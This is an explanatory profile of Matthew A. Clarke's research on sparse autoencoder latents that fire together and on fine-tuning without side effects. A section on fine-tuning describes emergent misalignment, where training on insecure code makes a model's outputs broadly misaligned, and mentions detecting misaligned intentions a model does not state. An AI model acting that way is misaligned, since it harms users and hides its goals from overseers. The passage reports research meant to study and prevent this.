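# Matthew A. Clarke's research on sparse autoencoder features and selective generalization

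## Clarke's path into AI safety and the ideas his work builds on

Matthew A. Clarke is a computational biologist who moved from cancer research into AI safety in 2024. He is now a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. His two main public works in the field concern language models, the systems behind chatbots. In December 2024, he and two colleagues published a study of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into readable parts. The study examined what happens when several of those parts switch on together. In July 2025, he and four colleagues compared ways to train a model on a new task without making its behavior worse elsewhere.

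### From cancer networks to neural networks

Clarke says that during his PhD at the University of Cambridge he used computational network models to look for better combinations of breast cancer treatments. These models treat a cell's genes and proteins as nodes and their influences on one another as links, so a researcher can simulate blocking one node and follow the effects. As a postdoctoral researcher in Jasmin Fisher's lab at the UCL Cancer Institute in London, he built on this work to predict how tumors resist radiotherapy and which treatments would suit each patient. He has kept a visiting position at UCL, and his publication list includes preprints on lung cancer and cell signaling alongside his AI work.

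Clarke entered AI safety through a fellowship in the summer of 2024 at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which brings researchers from other sciences into the field. He worked there for three months on sparse autoencoders, mostly alone. To finish the project, he joined Hardik Bhatnagar, who had worked in computational neuroscience and at Microsoft Research, and Joseph Bloom, who supervised them both. The three sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Their request, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, set a minimum of $6,400 to cover a month's pay for two people at $3,000 each and $400 for computing.

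According to the request, Clarke made the move because he wanted to apply what he had learned from biological regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, to AI safety "and vice versa". On his Manifund profile, he more boldly calls his earlier field the "mechanistic interpretability of genetic networks". Mechanistic interpretability means trying to explain what a neural network does by finding its working parts and how they interact.

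A cell and a model are both large webs of simple parts whose joint behavior is hard to predict from any one part. But a biologist can observe only a fraction of a cell, with noise, while anyone who has a model's files can record and change every number inside it. Clarke offered the parallel as a bet that skills from biology would transfer, and it probably shows most in his choice of method. He drew networks of autoencoder units that fire together and looked for clusters in them, much as a network biologist might with genes. Bloom also has a background in biology, with a degree in computational biology and statistics, according to the research training program MATS in *Joseph Bloom*. He now heads the Model Transparency team at the institute where Clarke works.

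In spring 2025 Clarke took part in SPAR, another mentored research program, which led to the work on training in *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025). He shares first authorship of that paper equally with three others. His most recent paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), returns to biology and lists him as a joint first author from the AI Security Institute. It tests whether leaving material out of a model's training data works as a safeguard.

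### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next token through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a small unit that responds more or less strongly to its input.

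Early evidence suggested that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When a polysemantic neuron fires, it is hard to tell what the model is doing, because the neuron could be responding to any of these unrelated things.

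The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Korean".

A case with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. Suppose the features point in three directions spaced equally around a circle: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the two neurons hold the values 1 and 0. Multiplying these values by the matching coordinates of each direction and adding the products gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the features exactly. But if the first two features are present together at strength 1, each comes out at ½, half its true strength. The packing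 therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. The first neuron's value changes with all three features, so it looks polysemantic when viewed alone.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues themselves gave a counterexample, in which a model has one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally likely features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

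### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and few are active at a time, one can try to recover them from recorded activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. It takes one activation vector *x* and tries to rebuild it with only a few of its units, called latents, active. An SAE usually has many more latents than *x* has numbers.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent fires:

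f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a table of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU is the nonlinearity: it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, which lets most latents stay fully off. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent *i* a fixed direction dᵢ of length 1 and adds these up in proportion to how strongly the latents fire:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

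Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with latent activity and is weighted by λ. Activating a latent therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activations perfectly through any number of meaningless latents.

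An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. They found many latents with a single recognizable meaning, while the neurons had several.

In his October 2024 talk *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) said that SAEs promise to show what a model is "thinking" and so help people detect dangerous behavior and perhaps correct it. This would be simplest if every latent could be read on its own.

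But a latent is a unit of the SAE, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that it matches a feature of the model. The penalty can even discourage a match. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions always appear together, each at strength 1. With two separate latents, the penalty is 2λ. One latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same vector by firing at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ, so the penalty favors merging the two features into one latent.

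A related fault turned up in real SAEs. In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter and found that they failed to fire on some words where they should have. The right answer in this task is known for every token. Making the SAE larger or changing its sparsity did not seem to be enough to fix the problem. Bloom had supervised that project and Bhatnagar had worked on it, so the group was already wary of SAEs when it took up Clarke's subject. In a comment on the funding request, Bloom compared SAEs to a microscope whose users cannot yet tell scratches on the lens from real structure, and called this project a look at one of the scratches.

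Earlier papers, including Bricken and colleagues', often used "feature" for both a unit of the SAE and what that unit is supposed to capture, as did the title of Clarke's talk. In the finished study, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom call the unit a "latent" and use "feature" only for the second meaning. The distinction matters for all their findings because two latents that fire together might reflect how the model represents something, or only how the SAE has divided up that representation.

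### The renewed case for neurons

All of this assumes that neurons are too muddled to interpret directly, which several researchers have disputed since October 2026. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its standard examples. Many of those examples came from the image model InceptionV1, and the people who first studied it could make sense of almost no neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the model's design and says weak tools for studying neurons made the problem worse. When the model uses later improvements to the architecture but keeps the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

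Evidence from language models followed in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated passages, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels. In both, it pushes the model toward the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This result does not rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts on different occasions.

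Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, add in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter on any one token. In the one model they tested, they could switch off all but about 8 percent of the neurons in the chosen parts of each layer, and the prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 other models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent as the models grow. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rises about twentyfold, so anyone interpreting a large model would still have many neurons to examine, even if each one were clear.

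The dispute is unresolved, but it has already changed the purpose of SAE research. If neurons can be read directly, an SAE is an optional second model with its own faults, and studying those faults reveals less about language models than it once seemed to. Clarke's results on co-occurring latents would still be true of SAEs. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularize SAEs, has moved away from its aim of breaking whole models into components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety soon, such as detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not state.

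### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Clarke's 2025 work starts from a problem in fine-tuning language models. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then often fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, to teach it a skill or a manner. For each example, fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the desired answer more probable. It measures success on those examples alone. Many different settings of the weights would fit them about equally well, so the examples do not determine how the model will behave on other inputs.

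Fine-tuning is usually useful because what a model learns spreads beyond its training examples. A model that has seen a few thousand polite answers will be polite about new subjects too. In emergent misalignment, a bad trait spreads in the same way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the example that gave the phenomenon its name. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, meaning programs with security holes that an attacker could exploit, and the harm extended well beyond programming. As Azarbal and colleagues summarize the result, training on such code alone can make a model's outputs "wildly misaligned".

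One plausible explanation for why flawed code has this effect is that the model already has a general representation of harmful or malicious behavior from its initial training, and strengthening it is an easier way to fit the examples than learning a special rule for code. Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer some support for this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

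On that account, a developer who wants the skill without the side effect has to control which parts of the model learn it, or penalize its spread. While at SPAR, Clarke worked on a technique of the first type in *Gradient Routing*. Gradients determine how training changes each weight, and gradient routing blocks them from chosen parts of the network for chosen examples. Developers can use it to confine a dangerous capability to a small set of weights, as Maiwald and colleagues describe, and delete those weights before releasing the model. Clarke's project was to apply the method to emergent misalignment in models that keep learning over time.

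## How often SAE latents fire together

In the funding request for Clarke's first project, Clarke and colleagues asked what fraction of SAE latents people should interpret in groups rather than one by one. The answer depends partly on how often latents fire together and how much of that is more than coincidence.

### What independence means

Two latents are independent if one firing doesn't change the probability that the other fires. If latent *i* fires on a share p(i) of all tokens and latent *j* on a share p(j), independence implies that both fire on a share p(i) × p(j).

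Interpreting latents one at a time relies on them firing roughly independently. Researchers usually work out what a latent means by looking at the texts that activate it most. If latent A almost always fires alongside latent B, those texts will also have whatever property B tracks, so researchers can't tell from the texts which latent tracks which property. The SAE also adds the two latents' contributions together when it reconstructs the model's activations, so the pair might represent something that neither represents alone.

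Latents can match real features without firing independently, though. A latent for French topics and a latent for the word "Paris" would fire together more often than chance even if each matched a real feature. Independent firing also wouldn't show that latents can be interpreted separately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested this by steering, which means turning a latent up or down artificially. It reports that steering a latent generally affected many concepts, even when the SAE's training data contained all the concepts evenly. Co-occurrence can point to latents that may need to be interpreted together, but it can't prove that they do.

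### From activations to clusters

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used two existing sets of SAEs for their December 2024 study. Bloom had trained the first set on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its SAEs range in width from 768 to 49,152 latents, doubling at each step, which makes them convenient for studying the effect of width. The second set was Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's newer and larger Gemma-2-2b.

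The authors ran text through each model in batches of 4,096 tokens and recorded which latents fired. To reduce noise, they counted a GPT-2 Small latent as active only if its activation exceeded 1.5. The field has no standard cutoff. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used a cutoff of 1 in a similar analysis of Gemma-2-2b, while *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) calibrated a separate cutoff for each latent.

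Clarke and his coauthors then counted how often each pair of latents fired on the same token. This is a stricter standard than the one used by Li and colleagues, who counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, a method that mostly picks up shared subject matter. In Gemma-2-2b, many latents fired together on the special token that marks the start of a text, so Clarke and his coauthors left special tokens out of their counts for that model.

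Raw co-occurrence counts are misleading because a few latents fire on so many tokens that they overlap with almost every other latent. The authors therefore scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 tokens, latent A fires on 400, latent B on 300, and both on 200. If A and B were independent, they would fire together on about 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.03 = 12 tokens, so they fire together about 17 times as often as expected by chance. At least one of them fires on 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 tokens, which gives a Jaccard score of 200/500 = 0.4. A third latent, C, fires on 9,000 tokens, independently of A. A and C fire together on 360 tokens, so a raw count would rank them as more closely linked than A and B, but their Jaccard score is only 360/9,040, or 0.04.

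Jaccard similarity also has weaknesses, which latents D and E illustrate. D also fires on 9,000 tokens, independently of C. E fires on only 40 tokens, all among the 400 that A fires on. The last column gives the phi coefficient (φ), a correlation that is zero when two latents fire independently.

| Pair | Joint firings | Expected if independent | Jaccard | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 200 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
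| A and C | 360 | 360 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C and D | 8,100 | 8,100 | 0.82 | 0 |
| A and E | 40 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

C and D get the highest Jaccard score despite having no association, because Jaccard similarity doesn't correct for chance. This is a problem only for latents that fire very often. Two independent latents that each fire on 1 percent of tokens score just 0.005. The low score for A and E probably matters more, because E never fires without A, yet the pair ranks well below A and B. Clarke's group partly wanted this effect, to discount cases where one latent's tokens include all of another's, but it also hides some links between general and specific latents. Li and colleagues compared five such measures and found that φ best matched how the SAE arranges its latents' directions.

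Even a high score between rare latents may only mean that the two are redundant. For SAEs trained on image models, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) flags pairs with a Jaccard score above 0.5 as potentially redundant.

The scores define a network in which latents are points and each pair that co-occurs has a link. At first, weak links connect nearly all the latents to each other. Clarke and colleagues removed every link below a threshold. For each SAE, they used binary search to look for the lowest threshold that kept the largest connected group to 200 latents or fewer. The groups that remained are the clusters. Many latents had no links left, and they called these isolated.

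To see what a cluster does, they collected tokens that activated it and recorded the activations of only the latents in that cluster. A cluster of five latents gives five numbers per token, which is too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. In a cluster of two latents that always fired at equal strength, all the points would lie on one line, and the first direction would capture all the variation. Plotting the tokens along two or three of these directions gives a map on which tokens with a similar mix of latents usually sit close together. The map is based on the SAE's latents rather than the model's own activations, so any distortion in the SAE also affects the map.

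### What the counts showed

Many pairs of latents fired together much less often than they would have if they fired independently, and some fired together more often.

Avoidance is easy to explain in some cases. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would seldom both apply to the same token. Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified, also causes avoidance, because a general latent doesn't fire where a specific one has taken over its role. The clustering method keeps only strong positive links, so it can't group latents by avoidance. This may be a limitation, because Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that avoidance can be a sign that latents belong together when they divide up a continuous concept such as temperature. Their alternative, borrowed from the Ising model of magnetism, estimates how strongly each pair of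 latents tends to fire together or apart after accounting for all the others.

In GPT-2 Small, the average number of latents active on a token rose with SAE width and leveled off at around 30, which is about 0.06 percent of the latents at a width of 49,152. Pairs of latents fired together less often with each increase in width, and pairs that did so more than expected became less common. Clusters also shrank, most clearly when the authors left out isolated latents. The share of latents in any cluster fell, then leveled off. Co-occurrence and cluster size also fell with width in Gemma-2-2b.

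Another result bears on the question in the funding request. When the authors compared Gemma SAEs with different L0s and counted each cluster as one unit, the number of active units per token stayed close to the number of active latents. Most latents active on a token are therefore in different clusters, at least under this clustering method.

### The "red circle" explanation

Clarke and his coauthors suggest that a small SAE has to combine general latents, while a large one has room for more specific latents. With 20 colors and 20 shapes, an SAE needs 40 latents to cover each color and shape separately, and 400 to cover every combination. A narrow SAE therefore represents a red circle with two latents, "red" and "circle", that fire together. A wide SAE can use a single "red circle" latent instead, which the sparsity penalty favors.

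Whether combining features reduces the number of active latents depends on how many features are present at once. If a token involved three colors and three shapes in every pairing, separate latents would need six active units and combined latents nine. With only one color and one shape, separate latents would need two and a combined latent one. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) had already tested whether SAEs learn such combinations in place of the true features.

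SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small provide further evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second, much smaller SAE to reconstruct the latent directions of one with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and its latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. The "red circle" account predicts this, though the second SAE captured only 55 percent of the variation in the directions.

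If the account is right, a wide SAE has given the combination of "red" and "circle" its own latent, while the model may still represent the two separately. Less co-occurrence therefore doesn't mean that the SAE is closer to the model's own features. In his October 2024 talk, Clarke attributed the trend to feature splitting, where a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a large SAE. The two ideas are compatible, since "red" could split into "red circle" and "red square".

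*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when an SAE has too few latents for all the features, and the features are correlated, its latents pick up pieces of features that have no latent of their own. This could also explain the co-occurrence, because two latents that each carry a piece of the same missing feature could both fire when it appears. The mixing was far worse in narrow SAEs, especially at 4,096 latents and below, so it could produce the same width trend even if the latents were not usefully combining "red" and "circle".

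Other results also give reason to doubt the SAE. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that SAE training recovers far fewer of the true features once those features co-occur beyond a certain level. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) find that SAE encoders fit the combinations common in their training data and do badly on new ones. Latents that fire together may therefore be less trustworthy.

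### How much of the width trend comes from the method

Much of the fall in joint firing occurs because larger SAEs have more possible pairs of latents. Suppose exactly 30 latents fire on every token, forming 435 pairs. An SAE with 768 latents has 294,528 possible pairs, so the average pair fires together on about one token in 680. An SAE with 49,152 latents has about 1.2 billion possible pairs, so the average pair fires together on about one token in 2.8 million. This roughly 4,100-fold fall would occur whether or not the latents were independent.

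The more informative finding is that pairs that fire together more often than expected became less common. But this is hard to measure in wide SAEs. One of the study's counts used about two million tokens, in which the average pair at the largest width would fire together less than once. With so few cases, it is hard to distinguish a real association from chance for most pairs.

The 1.5 cutoff can't account for the fall in the raw rate. Without such a cutoff, Leask and colleagues report an average of 35.2 active latents at a width of 768 and 42.4 at 49,152. With those numbers, the average pair's rate still falls about 2,800-fold. The cutoff could still affect which pairs exceed the expected rate, and so understate or exaggerate that trend. Suppose "red" and "circle" have perpendicular directions and are each present at strength 1.2. A narrow SAE's two latents would both fall below the cutoff,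 while a wide SAE's "red circle" latent would fire at about 1.7 and count. The cutoff would then hide co-occurrence in the narrow SAE and understate the trend. If several weak latents instead fire alongside each strong one in wide SAEs, the cutoff would exaggerate the trend. The trend is similar in Gemma-2-2b, for which the authors don't list this cutoff, which suggests that the cutoff isn't the main cause.

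The cap of 200 latents is a bigger worry for the results on cluster size. It allows a single group to hold 26 percent of the latents at a width of 768, but only 0.4 percent at 49,152. In a hypothetical narrow SAE, 150 latents might form one region through links of strength 0.2, with 30 tight groups of five inside it joined by links of 0.4. The region is below the cap, so it stays whole. In an SAE twice as wide, the same region might have 300 latents in 60 tight groups. The search would then raise the threshold above 0.2, leaving only the groups of five. Average cluster size would drop from 150 to 5 although no link had weakened.

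How much this happened in practice is unclear. In Gemma-2-2b, clusters also shrank as L0 fell among SAEs of the same width, where the cap is the same share of the latents and so can't explain the difference. A direct check would use one Jaccard threshold for every width. One could also rerun the method on data shuffled so that each latent keeps its firing rate but fires independently of the others, to see what cluster sizes appear by chance.

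Levinson's experiment changed how the SAE learns but not its size, so it avoids both the width arithmetic and the cap. He trained two SAEs on GPT-2 Large, each with 20,480 latents and an average of 64 active per token, and penalized one for latents that were easy to build from shared parts. The penalty cut the average size of φ across latent pairs by 7.5 percent, far more than the variation between ordinary training runs. So at least some co-occurrence depends on the SAE's training objective and not only on the language model.

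Clarke and colleagues leave open whether co-occurrence would disappear in a large enough SAE. In his talk, Clarke said that latents fired together more often than chance even in large SAEs. The mixing that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured had not reached zero at 65,536 latents, their largest width. Under the "red circle" account, width alone probably won't eliminate co-occurrence. Four properties with 20 possible values each need 80 latents if each value has its own, but 160,000 if each combination does, which is more than three times the width of the largest SAE in Clarke's study.

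## Whether latents that fire together show composition or ambiguity

Counting how often latents fire together can identify a cluster, but not what its latents do together. Clarke and colleagues propose two explanations. In composition, each latent supplies part of one meaning, as "red" and "circle" would for a red circle. In ambiguity, each latent stands for a different possible meaning of a word, and more than one fires when the text doesn't settle which is right.

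Anyone using an SAE to read a model's activity needs to know which explanation applies. If latents for "red" and "circle" both fire, both describe the input, but if latents for two meanings of a word both fire, usually only one meaning is correct.

Composition would also be surprising, because the sparsity penalty pushes an SAE toward a local code, which has a separate unit for each concept, rather than a compositional code, which combines reusable units. In toy models, Anders, Neo and colleagues had found that SAEs learned combinations of features rather than the individual features.

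### Latents that combine

The clearest case of composition comes from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, in an SAE with about 16,000 latents. One cluster fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts, such as "one of the patron saints". One latent, the hub, fires in every case. The others, the spokes, fire in narrower cases. For example, one spoke fires for "some of" and another for "all of".

Other amounts activate a mixture of latents. On "many of", the hub fires together with both of those spokes, and the "some of" latent is stronger. On "almost all of", the "all of" latent is stronger. The balance between the two tracks the amount, and someone who knew only what each spoke meant could have predicted this. The separation was weakest between plain "one of" and phrases that give a total, such as "one of the three". The authors think this may be partly due to their labeling, which could miss a total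 mentioned far from the word "of".

In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, eight latents form a cluster for the days of the week. Seven of them fire on one day each. The eighth, the hub, looks like a second "Tuesday" latent when examined alone, and its role becomes clear only when it is examined with the others. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Friday" with and without a leading space. The "Friday" latent fires alone on the token with the space and together with the hub on the token without it. Clarke added in a later comment that when both latents fire, each is about half as strong as the day latent is when it fires alone.

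A fully local code would need 14 latents to represent seven days in two forms, but this cluster uses eight. A cluster for the months works similarly. Other hubs in layer 0 seem to separate "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, "-ist" from "-ism", and "German" from "Germans".

The "Tuesday" hub is the study's best evidence that reading latents one at a time can mislead. A researcher who labeled it from its top examples would think the model had detected Tuesday whenever "Friday" appeared without a space. Similarly, three latents in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2b all look like detectors for the word "first", but only one fires most on "first" when they are compared across "first", "second", "third" and so on. The other two fire about equally on all of these words.

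A cluster of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small is a less certain case. It fires inside the string of characters at the end of a social media link. Different latents fire at different distances from the start of the string, so their combined activity might indicate which of about ten positions a character occupies. The authors had not yet measured how accurate this would be.

In newer work, Bhalla and colleagues found the same kind of division in SAEs trained on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Some latents respond to the last digit of a year, so they fire on every tenth year, while others carry information about the decade. Ten latents of each kind would be enough to identify any year in a century.

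### Latents for rival meanings

The main example of ambiguity is another group of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which fires mostly on the word "how". One latent fires when "how" opens a question, as in "How did you guys meet?" Another fires when it expresses degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". Two more fire when it refers to the manner of doing something, as in "guidelines on how doctors can ethically use".

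Several latents fire at once on examples that fall between these clear cases, such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Clarke and his coauthors suggest that the split activity may represent the model's uncertainty about which use is meant.

The activations alone don't distinguish this case from the "of" cluster. In both, one latent fades as another grows while the text shifts from one clear case to the next. The authors distinguish them by reading the text. They call the "of" cluster composition because "many of" is a definite amount, and they call this case ambiguity because "how I train you" has two readings.

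The order in which a model processes text is a firmer basis for distinguishing composition from ambiguity. When Gemma reaches "of", it has already processed "many" or "almost all", so the amount is settled. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so at "how" it hasn't yet reached "difficult" or "did you guys meet". Its latents can reflect only the text so far and the model's predictions of what follows.

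The study's examples suggest that the words before "how" matter a great deal. All ten examples listed for the question latent begin with a capital "How". All ten for the manner latents follow a preposition such as "on" or "about", though one of them continues "how much wetland methane", which is about degree. Six of the ten for the degree latent follow "just". These latents may therefore detect common lead-ins to "how" rather than its grammatical uses. The uncertainty reading could still be right, because the lead-in is the model's best clue to what comes next. One could check this by looking at the model's predictions when the question and degree latents both fire. Under the uncertainty reading, words like "did" and words like "difficult" should both have substantial probability.

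A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b shows how easily a label can be wrong. It fires on possessive endings, and the authors say it separates named people, people in general, and objects. The examples for objects are distinct, but the two sets for people divide more neatly by spelling than by whether the person is named, since surnames appear in both. All eight examples in one set end in an apostrophe and "s", as in "Buyer's" and "Fisher's", and all eight in the other end in a bare apostrophe, as in "plaintiffs'" and "Jones'".

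Other work gives some support to the ambiguity explanation. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports that the groups of latents for nouns and verbs overlap on words that can be either.

### The missing "one"

A cluster in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b fires on the number words from "two" to "ten", but not on "one" or on digits. The strength of two of its latents tracks the size of the number. The authors first checked whether their clustering method had missed a latent for "one". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best picks out number words. The SAE latent closest to that direction fires most on "one", but it rarely fired together with the latents for other number words, so leaving it out of the cluster was correct.

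The authors suspect feature absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one. The sparsity penalty can cause this for the same reason it favors merging features that always appear together. Whenever the text contains "one", the features "number word" and "one" are both present. A latent for "one" that points partway toward "number word" can reconstruct both with a lower penalty than two latents would incur, so the general latent can stay off. The reconstruction is still perfect, but anyone relying on the "number word" latent would miss every "one".

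This account also explains the probe's result, because a latent that has absorbed "number word" points partly in that direction. It doesn't explain why "one" would be affected and "two" would not. The months cluster similarly lacks a latent for May, although the SAE contains an unclustered latent that seems to represent that month.

Both words have common uses outside their series, "one" as a pronoun and "may" as a verb. At layer 0, the model has had little chance to use context to distinguish these uses. It may therefore represent the two words differently from the other words in their series, in which case the gaps would come from the model rather than the SAE. Clarke and colleagues leave open whether the model or the SAE is responsible.

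### Clues in the shape of the graph

In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about how SAEs handle features that always occur together, Clarke suggested that the graph of links between latents might distinguish composition from ambiguity if the activations look alike under both. He wrote that composition seemed to go with a hub-and-spoke graph, in which the spokes link to the hub but hardly to one another. Ambiguous words normally gave a graph in which nearly every latent links to every other.

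We should expect this because a token can't be both Monday and Tuesday, so the latents for individual days don't fire together and only the hub connects them. Without the hub, a method that groups latents by joint firing would not have grouped the seven days. When a word is ambiguous, any two of its meanings might be plausible at once, so any two of the latents might fire together.

Clarke gave a counterexample in the cluster for positions in a link, which looks compositional but has no hub. The "red circle" example would probably have no hub either. With several colors and shapes, each color latent would link to the shapes but not to other colors, so no single latent would be at the center. A hub may therefore indicate one modifier shared by many words, which is only one kind of composition.

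The evidence for the pattern was also thin. Clarke's comment links to the same layer 18 cluster twice, perhaps by mistake, once as a weaker case of composition and once as the example of ambiguity. He presented the idea as a lead that might let researchers measure the difference, and said he had not worked out how far a graph's structure reveals its function.

### Whether the pattern belongs to the SAE or the model

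The case studies can't show how common either kind of cluster is. In Gemma-2-2b, the authors looked through plots of clusters with five to seven latents for ones they could interpret, and they say the search behind their wider list was not exhaustive. They also found Gemma's clusters generally harder to interpret than GPT-2's.

The study also reports no experiment that changes a latent and measures the effect on the model's output. The hub in the days cluster correlates with a missing space, but that doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses the hub's direction to represent a missing space.

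One of the authors' comparisons suggests that the SAE matters a good deal. The SAE with the "of" cluster averages about 80 active latents per token. Another SAE of the same width on the same layer averages 22 and has a similar cluster, but its categories are much more distinct, with less mixing between them. Since the model is the same, the amount of mixing must depend at least partly on the SAE.

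The authors accept much of this. They say that the link-position cluster may not reflect composition in the model, because a small SAE has to reuse a few latents where a larger one could give each position its own. They argue that the problem is limited because most latents in these clusters still make sense when read alone, as the latents for the seven days of the week do, and joint firing becomes less common in wider SAEs. They expect ambiguity to behave differently, since a wider SAE might have latents for more meanings of a word but still need several at once to represent a pun.

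In another comment on LessWrong, Clarke was more doubtful about composition. He wrote that its relation to any compositional code in the model was unclear, that the approach probably worked in only a few cases, and that it didn't seem scalable. He still thought SAEs might be doing something "more complex/weirder than only finding composed features".

No later paper discussed here tests Clarke's clusters. The 2026 papers by Bhalla and colleagues, by Dalili and Mahdavi, and by Bolik and colleagues don't cite his study, but all three are relevant to whether latents should be interpreted in groups.

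#### Features with more than one dimension

The strongest evidence that the days of the week have a structure in the model itself comes from Joshua Engels and colleagues, who reported in 2024, before Clarke's study, that language models arrange the days in a circle. A model could do this by placing day *k* at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), which would represent all seven days with two numbers, neither of which means anything by itself. Clarke and colleagues recovered a similar ring from their latents, and found that days without a leading space form a separate ring.

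Bhalla and colleagues added causal evidence by gradually shifting a model's activations from one typical value to another, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's. The probabilities of the model's output words changed smoothly. This supports a continuous structure in the model, but it doesn't show that any SAE latent captures that structure, because they moved the activations directly.

An SAE tends to break up a circle like this, and Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that the usual sparsity penalty favors doing so. Suppose two perpendicular latents cover the circle, and a day lies halfway between them at strength 1. Each latent must fire at about 0.71, so the penalty is 1.41λ. A single latent pointing straight at that day would incur a penalty of only λ, so adding latents around the circle lowers the penalty.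 If only one latent fires at a time, halving the error takes about twice as many latents on a circle and about four times as many on a sphere.

This helps explain the days cluster, which is only partly compositional. A shared latent represents the missing space, but the day has a local code, in which seven latents cover what may be a two-dimensional feature.

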